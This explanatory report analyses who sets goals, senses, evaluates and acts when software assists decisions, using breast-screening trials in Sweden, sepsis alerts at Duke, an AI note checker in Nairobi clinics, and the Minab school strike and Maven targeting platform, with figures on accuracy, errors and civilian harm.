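An analyst can combine these methods, and the best starting point depends on the question:

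| Question | Method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks suit a machine better than a person? | Fitts's list | How automation will change the remaining tasks |
| How much of each stage does a machine perform? | Stages and levels of automation | Who sets the overall goals, and how several people and machines coordinate |
| Who could help with a task, and can they see and influence it? | Coactive design | Whether the analysts have identified all the tasks |
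| Who could take over if the usual arrangement fails? | Cognitive work analysis | Who should have the authority to do so |
| How could a command cause harm even if all the equipment works? | Leveson's control structure | How likely the harm is, and which risk to accept |
| Whose absence would cut other members off from each other? | Network analysis | Whether the messages are true |

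## Who sets goals, senses, evaluates and acts in a medical decision?

Medical software usually contributes a score, a warning or a comment at one point in a longer process, and people do most of the rest. Researchers have studied this closely in breast screening in southern Sweden, sepsis alerts at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, and primary care visits in Nairobi.

| Function | Breast screening in Sweden | Sepsis alerts at Duke | Clinic visits in Nairobi |
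|---|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | The screening programme, and the trial team that chose the cut-offs | The project team that defined what to warn about, and the doctor who decides to treat | The clinics' managers and the clinician |
| Sensing | A radiographer and an X-ray machine | Emergency staff, who enter measurements in the patient's record | The clinician, who examines the patient and types notes |
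| Evaluation | Software scores the images, and one or two radiologists read them | Software estimates the risk, a nurse reviews it and a doctor judges the case | The clinician makes a diagnosis, and a language model comments on it |
| Action | Staff call the woman back for tests | Emergency staff treat the patient | The clinician prescribes, treats or refers |

### From mammogram to recall

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray), but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need only one reader. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

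1. A radiographer takes two views of each breast.
2. Software called Transpara gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. About a tenth of all scans fall at each level.
3. One radiologist reads the scan if the score is 9 or lower, and two read it if the score is 10.
4. The readers can see the score. They first study the images unaided and then, for scores of 8 to 10, turn on marks that highlight suspicious areas.
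5. They clear the woman or recall her for further tests. They can also refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

The readers were told to recall women whose scores were in the top 1 per cent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The software therefore never recalled anyone itself, but it affected how many experts looked at a scan and what they expected to find.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the newest result, on cancers diagnosed between screenings or within two years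 of the last one.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed for screening results | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
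| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom readers cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings was 12 per cent lower with AI, but an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that the rate was no more than 20 per cent higher with AI. The trial is therefore good evidence that radiologists can do far fewer readings without missing many more cancers, but weaker evidence that AI reduces the number they miss.

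The higher sensitivity with AI, 80.5 per cent, is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers found between screenings, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55). Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings. The other extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, and that the number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not rise. This makes it less likely that most of the extra cancers were harmless, but longer follow-up is needed to be sure.

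All of these results come from the workflow rather than the algorithm. The 44 per cent reduction in readings is the clearest example. If nine scans in ten go to one reader and the tenth goes to two, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45 per cent reduction before counting the meetings about difficult cases. The same software would not reduce readings in a hospital that kept two readers for every scan.

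The extra cancers are harder to explain. They could be due to the marks on the images, closer attention when the score was high, the instruction about the top 1 per cent, or some combination. The trial cannot separate these effects because it compared the whole procedure with standard reading. It largely rules out a difference in the radiologists' skill, because they rolled a die before each session to determine which group's scans they would read.

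A hospital that changes the trial's workflow cannot assume it will get the same results. In the trial, for example, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. Outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* add that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of X-ray machine.

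### How a threshold sets a goal

Radiologists cannot recall only the women who have cancer, so someone has to decide how likely cancer must be to justify a recall. This threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a woman's probability of cancer is *p*, and missing a cancer is *R* times as bad as recalling a healthy woman. The expected harm of clearing her is *p* × *R*, and the expected harm of recalling her is 1 − *p*. Recall is the better choice when *pR* > 1 − *p*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/(1 + *R*).

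If missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or 2 per cent.

Among 100 women who each have a 3 per cent chance of cancer, on average three have it and 97 do not. If one missed cancer is judged as harmful as 20 needless recalls, clearing all the women does as much harm as 60 needless recalls. Recalling them all would cause 97, so it is better to clear them. If the ratio is 50 instead, clearing them does as much harm as 150 needless recalls, so it is better to recall them. The women, their scans and the software are the same in both cases, and only the judgement of relative harm differs. Choosing a threshold therefore sets a goal, even if it looks like a technical adjustment.

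The calculation assumes that the probability is accurate and that a recall will find the cancer. Transpara's score isn't a probability, but earlier studies allow a rough conversion. According to Lång and colleagues, 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If this held in the trial, about 5.7 per cent of the women with a score of 10 had a cancer that screening could find, compared with less than 0.1 per cent of the others.

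The figure of 5.7 per cent is above the threshold for a ratio of 20, but recalling every woman with a score of 10 would be a mistake. It would mean recalling about 100 women in every 1,000, whereas the radiologists in the AI group recalled 21. The 5.7 per cent is an average across women who differ greatly, and the radiologists can often see those differences in the images.

The researchers chose a score of 9.8 as the cut-off for the strongest recommendation because it selected the top 1 per cent of scans. This fixes how many women get the recommendation but not how likely they are to have cancer. In a population with half as much cancer, the same 1 per cent would probably include more healthy women, so following the recommendation would imply a higher ratio of healthy women to women with cancer.

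In the trial, the AI group had 76 more cancers detected than the other group, with only seven more false alarms (772 versus 765). If the extra cancers were worth finding, the AI-supported procedure would be better at almost any ratio. The ratio matters much more when a hospital considers moving the cut-offs.

### From a sepsis score to a treated patient

Sepsis is a life-threatening complication of infection. It is treatable, especially if doctors recognise it early, but can be hard to diagnose. Duke's hospital developed Sepsis Watch, which uses deep learning to estimate which patients in the emergency department are likely to develop sepsis.

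The project team set several goals before the software produced its first warning. It had to agree on a definition of sepsis that a computer could apply to patients' records in real time, and decide how far ahead to predict it. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which ran the project, the team chose 12 hours because clinicians could act on a warning within that period.

The warnings go first to rapid response nurses, who are experienced with patients whose condition is getting worse. The nurses began reviewing the warnings on 5 November 2018, according to Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how the software was developed and fitted into this work. A nurse watches the list of patients and their risks, checks the records of those at high risk, and telephones the doctor in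 the emergency department. The doctor then decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis.

The doctor was responsible for the patient and could examine them, while the nurse was calling from elsewhere about a computer's estimate. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, an article in WIRED, reports that some doctors responded with indifference or suspicion. When they asked why the software had flagged a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro had little to tell them. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she said. The US rules on decision-support software try to avoid this problem by asking that professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation.

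The calls also reversed the usual hierarchy, because a nurse was now prompting a doctor to reconsider the doctor's own patient. Elish and Watkins's *Repairing Innovation* describes such disruptions as breakages in the hospital's social structure, and the nurses' response as repair work. For example, the nurses used what they knew about the emergency team's schedule and developed ways of passing on a warning that doctors would find more acceptable. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a conversation with Sarro and a manager of the project, describes the nurses as mending norms and expectations.

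The nurse evaluates the warning, persuades the doctor, and builds common ground with the doctor that the software cannot build. A hospital that installed the same software without the nurses would therefore have a different and possibly much less effective system. A simple diagram of the workflow would leave out this work and show the nurse only passing on a message.

The word "repair" suggests that the doctors' resistance was a fault to correct, but some of it may have been justified. A doctor who has just examined a patient may know something that is not yet in the record. The fieldwork is better evidence of how people worked than of whether more patients survived. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018), an earlier paper from the same research, drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. That is enough to discover work the designers had not planned, but not to measure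 how often this work changed a patient's treatment.

### A language model that checks the notes

At Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, software comments on decisions that clinicians are already making. The clinics are mostly staffed by clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool sends their notes to a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns green if it finds no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. The clinician makes the final decision in every case, and can ignore a yellow warning but has to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

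Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard an unusual sound through her stethoscope when she examined an infant, and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says she would have missed it without AI Consult, which checks her work. The model cannot listen to a heart, but its comments on a clinician's notes can lead the clinician to look for more information. Evaluation can therefore come before sensing as well as after it.

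*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who didn't, across 39,849 visits. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians at each of 15 clinics to the two groups. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from.

The clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35 to 29 per cent, and the share with a treatment error from about 57 to 50 per cent. These rates are rough because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

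Getting clinicians to act on the warnings took more than installing the tool. An earlier version had required them to click a button to ask for advice, and they used it in only about 60 per cent of visits. The new version ran automatically whenever they finished a section of the notes, but at first 35 to 40 per cent of visits still ended with an unresolved red warning. The rate was similar in the other group, where the software ran but nobody could see its output, so showing people the warnings had made almost no difference.

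Penda then made several changes:

- Engineers cut the average wait for a response to under three seconds.
- Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others.
- Managers asked clinicians to type their notes during the visit, because some patients had already collected their medicine by the time a warning appeared.
- Clinicians received their own rate of unresolved red warnings and saw how they ranked among their peers.

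The rate fell to 20 per cent in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent in the group without it. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from a statistically insignificant 4 per cent in the first month to 13 per cent afterwards. Because the changes overlapped, we can't tell which helped most.

Ranking clinicians this way gave them a new goal, to resolve red warnings. Resolving them was usually sensible, since physicians found a treatment error in 68 per cent of visits that ended with a red treatment warning, compared with 34 per cent of those that ended with green. But they found no such error in the other 32 per cent of red cases, so a clinician who rightly overruled the software could still get a worse ranking. This pressure could encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence.

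### Did patients get better?

In the first Penda study, 3.8 per cent of patients whose clinicians had AI support said eight days later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of those whose clinicians did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60 per cent of patients could not be reached or did not answer. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of treatment. Those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had wanted a prescription.

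Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at Penda's clinics and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, emergency care or a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it.

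After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with odds from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2 to 1 per cent, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They also tested only one version of one model, and newer models might do better.

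The trial found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, but some of the possible benefit was lost because clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92 per cent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 per cent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent and not at all in 23 per cent. The researchers had added no incentives to use the tool.

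A case from the earlier study shows how serious this gap can be. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month. The software had produced several red warnings that recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. This evaluation may have been right, but it did not lead to action. The warnings were not yet reliably visible, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

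### Who chooses the ratio?

No single person or organisation chose how to weigh the two kinds of mistake in these workflows. In the Swedish trial, the manufacturer supplied the score, and the research team decided which scores called for a second reader and which called for a recall unless the scan was an obvious false alarm. The team also defined success in a way that allowed cancers between screenings to rise by up to 20 per cent, or about 35 more per 100,000 women at the rate of 1.76 per 1,000 seen without AI. The radiologists still made the recall decisions, and two of them could decide differently about the same scan because they weighed the harms differently.

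The hospital at Duke also developed the software, so its staff made choices that an outside vendor might otherwise have made. The people who receive the warnings can still change the effective threshold. If a nurse decides that a warning is not worth a call, or a doctor waits for more evidence before treating, the patient's risk has to be higher than the software's threshold before treatment starts.

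Penda's clinical quality team wrote its thresholds into the language model's instructions, using definitions and examples. The team decided that missing vital signs should always produce a red warning. Warnings about incomplete medical histories were often reasonable too, but the team relaxed that threshold because there were so many that acting on them all would have changed the clinics' work too much. Each needless warning also makes clinicians a little more likely to ignore later ones, including those that matter, so the harm of a needless warning varies, though the simple formula treats it as fixed.

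OpenAI also has some influence, because its model applies Penda's definitions and another model might apply them more strictly. Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that the tool was outside its remit, which left the thresholds largely to the clinics, subject to the approvals needed for the research.

Both kinds of mistake harm patients, yet patients have little influence over any of these thresholds. One woman might accept 50 needless recalls to avoid one missed cancer and another only 20, but the same cut-off applies to both.

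## Who sets goals, senses, evaluates and acts in a military strike?

Unlike a doctor, who can usually examine the patient after a software warning, the people who approve a military strike rarely see the target themselves. They may rely on a record that someone else made years earlier. In the US armed forces, analysts, planners, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all help turn such a record into an attack. They now do much of this work in the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir built for the Pentagon.

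### From a record to a missile

The armed forces call this sequence the "kill chain". The US targeting doctrine is not public, but Bloomberg reporters have read it, and the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* carries their account of parts of it. They read a version revised in April 2026, so it may differ from the rules in force earlier that year. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes what usually happens to a "deliberate" target, which the military selects in advance. In simplified form, the steps are:

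| Step | Who does it | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Describe sites in a database and keep the entries up to date | Intelligence analysts and imagery specialists | Sensing and evaluation |
| Decide what the operation should achieve | Political leaders and the commander | Goal setting |
| Propose and rank targets that serve this aim | Targeting staff, now with Maven | Evaluation, partly goal setting |
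| Check the intelligence behind the targets ("vetting") | Intelligence officials, if the commander asks | Evaluation |
| Review legality and the risk to civilians | Military lawyers, sometimes with civilian-harm specialists | Evaluation |
| Decide to strike | The commander | Goal setting |
| Look at the target again in the last 24 to 48 hours | Human reviewers | Sensing and evaluation |
| Launch the weapon | The launch crew and the missile | Action |
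| Assess the damage | Intelligence analysts | Sensing and evaluation |

The commander has the authority to strike and is responsible for that decision. Commanders and planners must also distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Vetting, in which officials review new images and any disagreement about what a site is, remains optional. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip it before the first day of a new campaign.

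Most of these steps depend on MIDB, a database that dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to enter data by hand. It is the official source for lists of targets and of places the military must not strike. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office found it unable to meet current needs, but its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, analysts needed more than a year to update the entries for the most important targets there.

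### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Air defence has a much shorter kill chain. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people on board the two aircraft. The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Classification and engagement were largely automated, so the crews' main role was to stop a mistaken engagement in time. A British board of inquiry found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

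In both cases a machine misread live radar data, and people failed to correct the error in the moments they had. The 2026 US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, began with a database error that people had years to correct.

### The strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, which stood next to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres, so the school was one of several buildings hit.

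Counts of the dead differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. Amnesty International's figure is 156 people, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a reconstruction by Bloomberg, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children.

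Nearly everything known about the decisions behind the strike comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN. Some of them took part in the Pentagon's investigation. Outsiders cannot check their statements against the investigators' report. The two news organisations may also have talked to some of the same people, so agreement between their stories is weaker confirmation than it appears.

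**Goal setting.** The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the operation, looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's armed forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on its list. Officials told Bloomberg that the order left less time for finalising targets. A goal like this can weaken evaluation even if nobody decides to be less careful, because doubling the number of targets halves the time for each if staff and hours stay the same.

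**Sensing.** Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the military compound. By 2016, a fence separated the school from the compound, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website. Evidence that the building was a school was therefore available, some of it publicly online.

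In 2019 an intelligence analyst recorded in a digital tool that the site had changed. The tool was not connected to MIDB, and the note never reached military commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody corrected the entry. Citing CNN, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that as war approached, analysts updated the records of mobile and higher-threat targets first. This order makes sense for locating targets, because a missile launcher can move and a building cannot, but it can leave a change in a building's use unrecorded.

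**Evaluation.** MIDB still listed the site as a Guard facility, but early accounts differed on what kind. One person told reporters it was listed as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Later accounts describe the site as a naval facility.

Centcom's staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images and radar. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them and recommend weapons. Officials told Bloomberg that preparing a list of proposed targets used to take hours, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The school site was among the recommended targets for the first day.

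Accounts of the language model inside Maven, Anthropic's Claude, are less consistent. Albergotti describes it as summarising documents, while Military Times reports that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Ranking targets would give it a much larger role, extending from evaluation towards goal setting.

**Action.** A commander approved the strike, and a crew launched the missiles that hit the school. There is no public evidence that the weapons malfunctioned. Rules on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the strike, because people selected the target and approved the attack.

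### How the error passed so many checks

At least six checks could have exposed the false entry:

| Check | What could have exposed the error | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the building after 2019 | The analyst's remark or newer images | Nobody updated the target database |
| Warnings that the intelligence was old | A fresh look at the site | Senior commanders approved strikes anyway |
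| Work in Maven | A comparison with newer or public information | Some staff expected the software to flag old data |
| Legal review | Evidence that civilians used the building | Unknown |
| Civilian-harm review | A map of civilian life around the target | Nobody on the team reviewed the site |
| Final look before the strike | A comparison of old and current images | It is unclear whether anyone requested one |

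More checks make a mistake less likely only if they can fail separately. Suppose that each of three reviewers, given recent images, would overlook one school in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overlook the same school only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if they all use the same image from before the school opened, all three will miss it, and so would a fourth reviewer using that image.

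The checks at Minab seem to have relied on the target's description without testing it. A lawyer who reads that a site is a naval facility can correctly conclude that attacking a naval facility is lawful, and a commander can correctly conclude that destroying one would serve the operation's aim. Even comparing the targets with the no-strike list would probably not have helped, because the military keeps both in MIDB, which listed the school as a naval facility. In Leveson's terms, several controllers had the same false process model.

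The warnings about old intelligence, by contrast, depended on the date of a record rather than its description of the site. They appeared in the Pentagon's targeting systems, but senior commanders set them aside. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, quotes two sources who said that commanders did this for "expediency" and that it contributed directly to the strike on the school. Another CNN source described the intelligence as "obviously old info."

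Such a warning may be less informative than it seems in hindsight. Much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old, so similar warnings would have applied to many sites that were still military. Commanders could have learned from them that an entry needed checking, but not which of the old entries were wrong. Clinicians in Nairobi had a milder version of this problem when their software produced too many warnings to act on. The commanders could still have postponed strikes on fixed sites until someone had looked at new images, though this would have made the first-day assault smaller.

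A civilian-harm review might also have brought in separate information, because reviewers map the civilian surroundings and check for noncombatants. The Pentagon expanded this work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later dismantled most of it, and Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that the team did not review Minab partly because of these cuts and partly because someone decided not to involve it in the planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory. The officials did not know whether a review would have raised doubts about the site.

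### People, data or software?

The officials who described the investigation to Bloomberg listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. They said some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag old information and inconsistencies, though it isn't clear why. Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

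Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that the people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. If this happened at Centcom, the staff could have believed that Maven was checking the age of the data while Palantir believed that the government was.

Former military officials and others told Albergotti in March that the fault lay with the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists over many years. They said analysts overlooked changes in the satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have revealed the school. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge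 of the strike, told Military Times that the missiles had almost certainly hit the coordinates they were given.

All of these people may have an interest in the answer. Palantir has a $1.3 billion contract to protect, and officers might prefer to blame software rather than their commanders. The one former official Albergotti names, Jack Shanahan, was the founding director of Project Maven, the programme from which the platform developed. But he also warned about relying too much on machine outputs and cutting human review short.

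The two explanations could both be true. People made the false entry and left it uncorrected, which explains how a school came to be on the list. Over-reliance on Maven could explain why nobody removed it in the final days. But CNN's reporting casts some doubt on the second explanation. If commanders saw warnings about old data and ignored them, a warning from Maven might not have changed their minds either. The staff who relied on Maven may never have seen the other warnings, but this isn't clear from the public accounts.

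After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. If so, software can help with this check, but this does not show that the lack of the feature caused the strike or that Palantir should have provided it earlier.

No public source establishes any of the following:

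- that Maven ranked the site higher than planners working by hand would have done
- that a particular reviewer skipped a check because of Maven
- that Claude processed any document about the site
- that a slower process using the same database would have spared the school

The last point is the hardest to resolve. People can misidentify a target without this software, as they did in the Kabul drone strike, which was carried out without Maven, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). But software could increase the number of such mistakes, without making any itself, by allowing more strikes. If one in a hundred listed sites is wrong, a force will hit about one wrong site when it strikes 100 and about ten when it strikes 1,000. The administration chose to demand so many targets, but Maven may have made it possible to process them in time.

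Human approval may also involve less scrutiny at this speed. In a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Experiments on automation bias study similar behavior, but the officer was not talking about Minab.

### What the investigations have found

A United Nations fact-finding mission reported on 17 September 2026 reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike on the school and that it was a war crime. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports the same finding about another US strike in February, on a sports facility. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission also concluded that a Tomahawk was aimed at the school and counted at least 156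 dead there. A stray missile is therefore unlikely.

The mission said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It based this finding on "reasonable grounds", a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The finding does not depend on whether people or software made the error, because the duty to verify applies in either case. The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report.

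The Pentagon's inquiry has two parts, a standard three-stage damage assessment and a separate, independent investigation. Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts normally review all the relevant images and other intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

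That investigation began in March under a general from outside Centcom, who submitted a report in April. Centcom then kept the report for further review. The US official said this delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. According to CNN's sources, only a handful of officers could read the interviews with those involved in the strike. So the officers still planning attacks on Iran could learn little from it.

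In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources saying that officials intended to delay publishing the report until after the US elections at the earliest. The House of Representatives' defence bill would require the Pentagon to give a congressional committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing, so the 30 days might not start for some time.

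The elections have passed without an explanation. On 22 November, Congress and the public still had not learned the reasons for the strike, among other things, according to *The Atlantic* as cited in Al-Manar's *The Atlantic accuse l’administration Trump de cacher des informations*. Al-Manar belongs to Hezbollah, an ally of Iran, but 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) reports the same point from the *Atlantic* article.

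### Maven in Somalia

Researchers have also looked beyond the single case of Minab for a pattern across many strikes. Project Maven began in 2017 with the task of recognising people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage, which is narrower than what the platform does today. That December, the US military introduced it at an airbase in Somalia, where US forces were fighting the insurgent group Al Shabaab.

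Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined whether civilian harm changed after the software arrived. Airwars records alleged US strikes and the minimum number of civilians reported killed in them. The analysis compares the two years before December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the figures from the version in *The Intercept*:

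| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths per strike rose from 0.39 (25 deaths in 64 strikes) to 0.52 (79 deaths in 153 strikes). At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 to more deaths per strike. An explanation of the increase in deaths therefore mainly has to show why there were more strikes.

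Finding more targets was one of Maven's purposes, so the software could have contributed. But any of three other changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without Maven. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which, as The Intercept (2020) explained, removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

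The starting date is also uncertain. According to Kraus, special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it could sometimes help them detect people and vehicles, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The "after" period therefore includes time when Maven was installed but not in use. It would be more informative to compare with a similar conflict where the rules changed but Maven was not introduced, though such a conflict may not exist.

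Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but does not claim to have proved that it caused the deaths. This is a fair criticism, but the data cannot rule out a benefit either, because civilian deaths might have risen even more without the software. In response to questions from Airwars, Palantir called its technology critical to protecting civilians.

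Data on the software's accuracy are also of limited help. Military Times cites Pentagon figures published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are relevant to drone footage in Somalia, although they do not come from there. They have little bearing on Minab, where the target was a fixed site that people had already classified.

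The software's role is clearer in a strike during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack that killed two men and severely injured a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If this account of the raid is right, the attack would probably not have happened without the detection. But the software seems to have been right about the vehicle, and the reports do not indicate that it classified the men as fighters. If Barakat is telling the truth, the fatal error was probably in the human evaluation that followed.

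Researchers can rarely trace the software's part in this way, because the Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI and may not always know. In February 2024, US air strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A few weeks later, a senior US official said AI had helped identify the targets. But when asked later, Centcom said it "did not know" whether AI had played a part, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026).

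## Do people and machines decide better together than apart?

Records of real strikes and treatments rarely show what people would have decided without the software. In an experiment, researchers can give the same kinds of case to people alone, to the software alone and to people who use the software. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe a study in which other researchers did this. Two of its tasks had these shares of correct answers:

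| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In both tasks, people did better with the AI than without it, which is called human augmentation. Only the bird task showed complementarity, in which the combination beats both the person alone and the AI alone. For the hotel reviews, the AI alone was more accurate than people working with it.

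Many studies test only for augmentation, meaning whether people decide better with a machine than without one. The trials at Penda's clinics in Nairobi, for example, never tested the language model by itself. Augmentation is the right test where law, ethics or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine. But it cannot show whether the person and machine together decide better than the machine alone.

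### When a second opinion helps

Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, so the odds of disease are 1 to 9. An AI and a human reader examine each patient's scan. The AI correctly classifies 90 per cent of patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and 90 per cent of those without it (its specificity). The human reader correctly classifies 80 per cent of each group.

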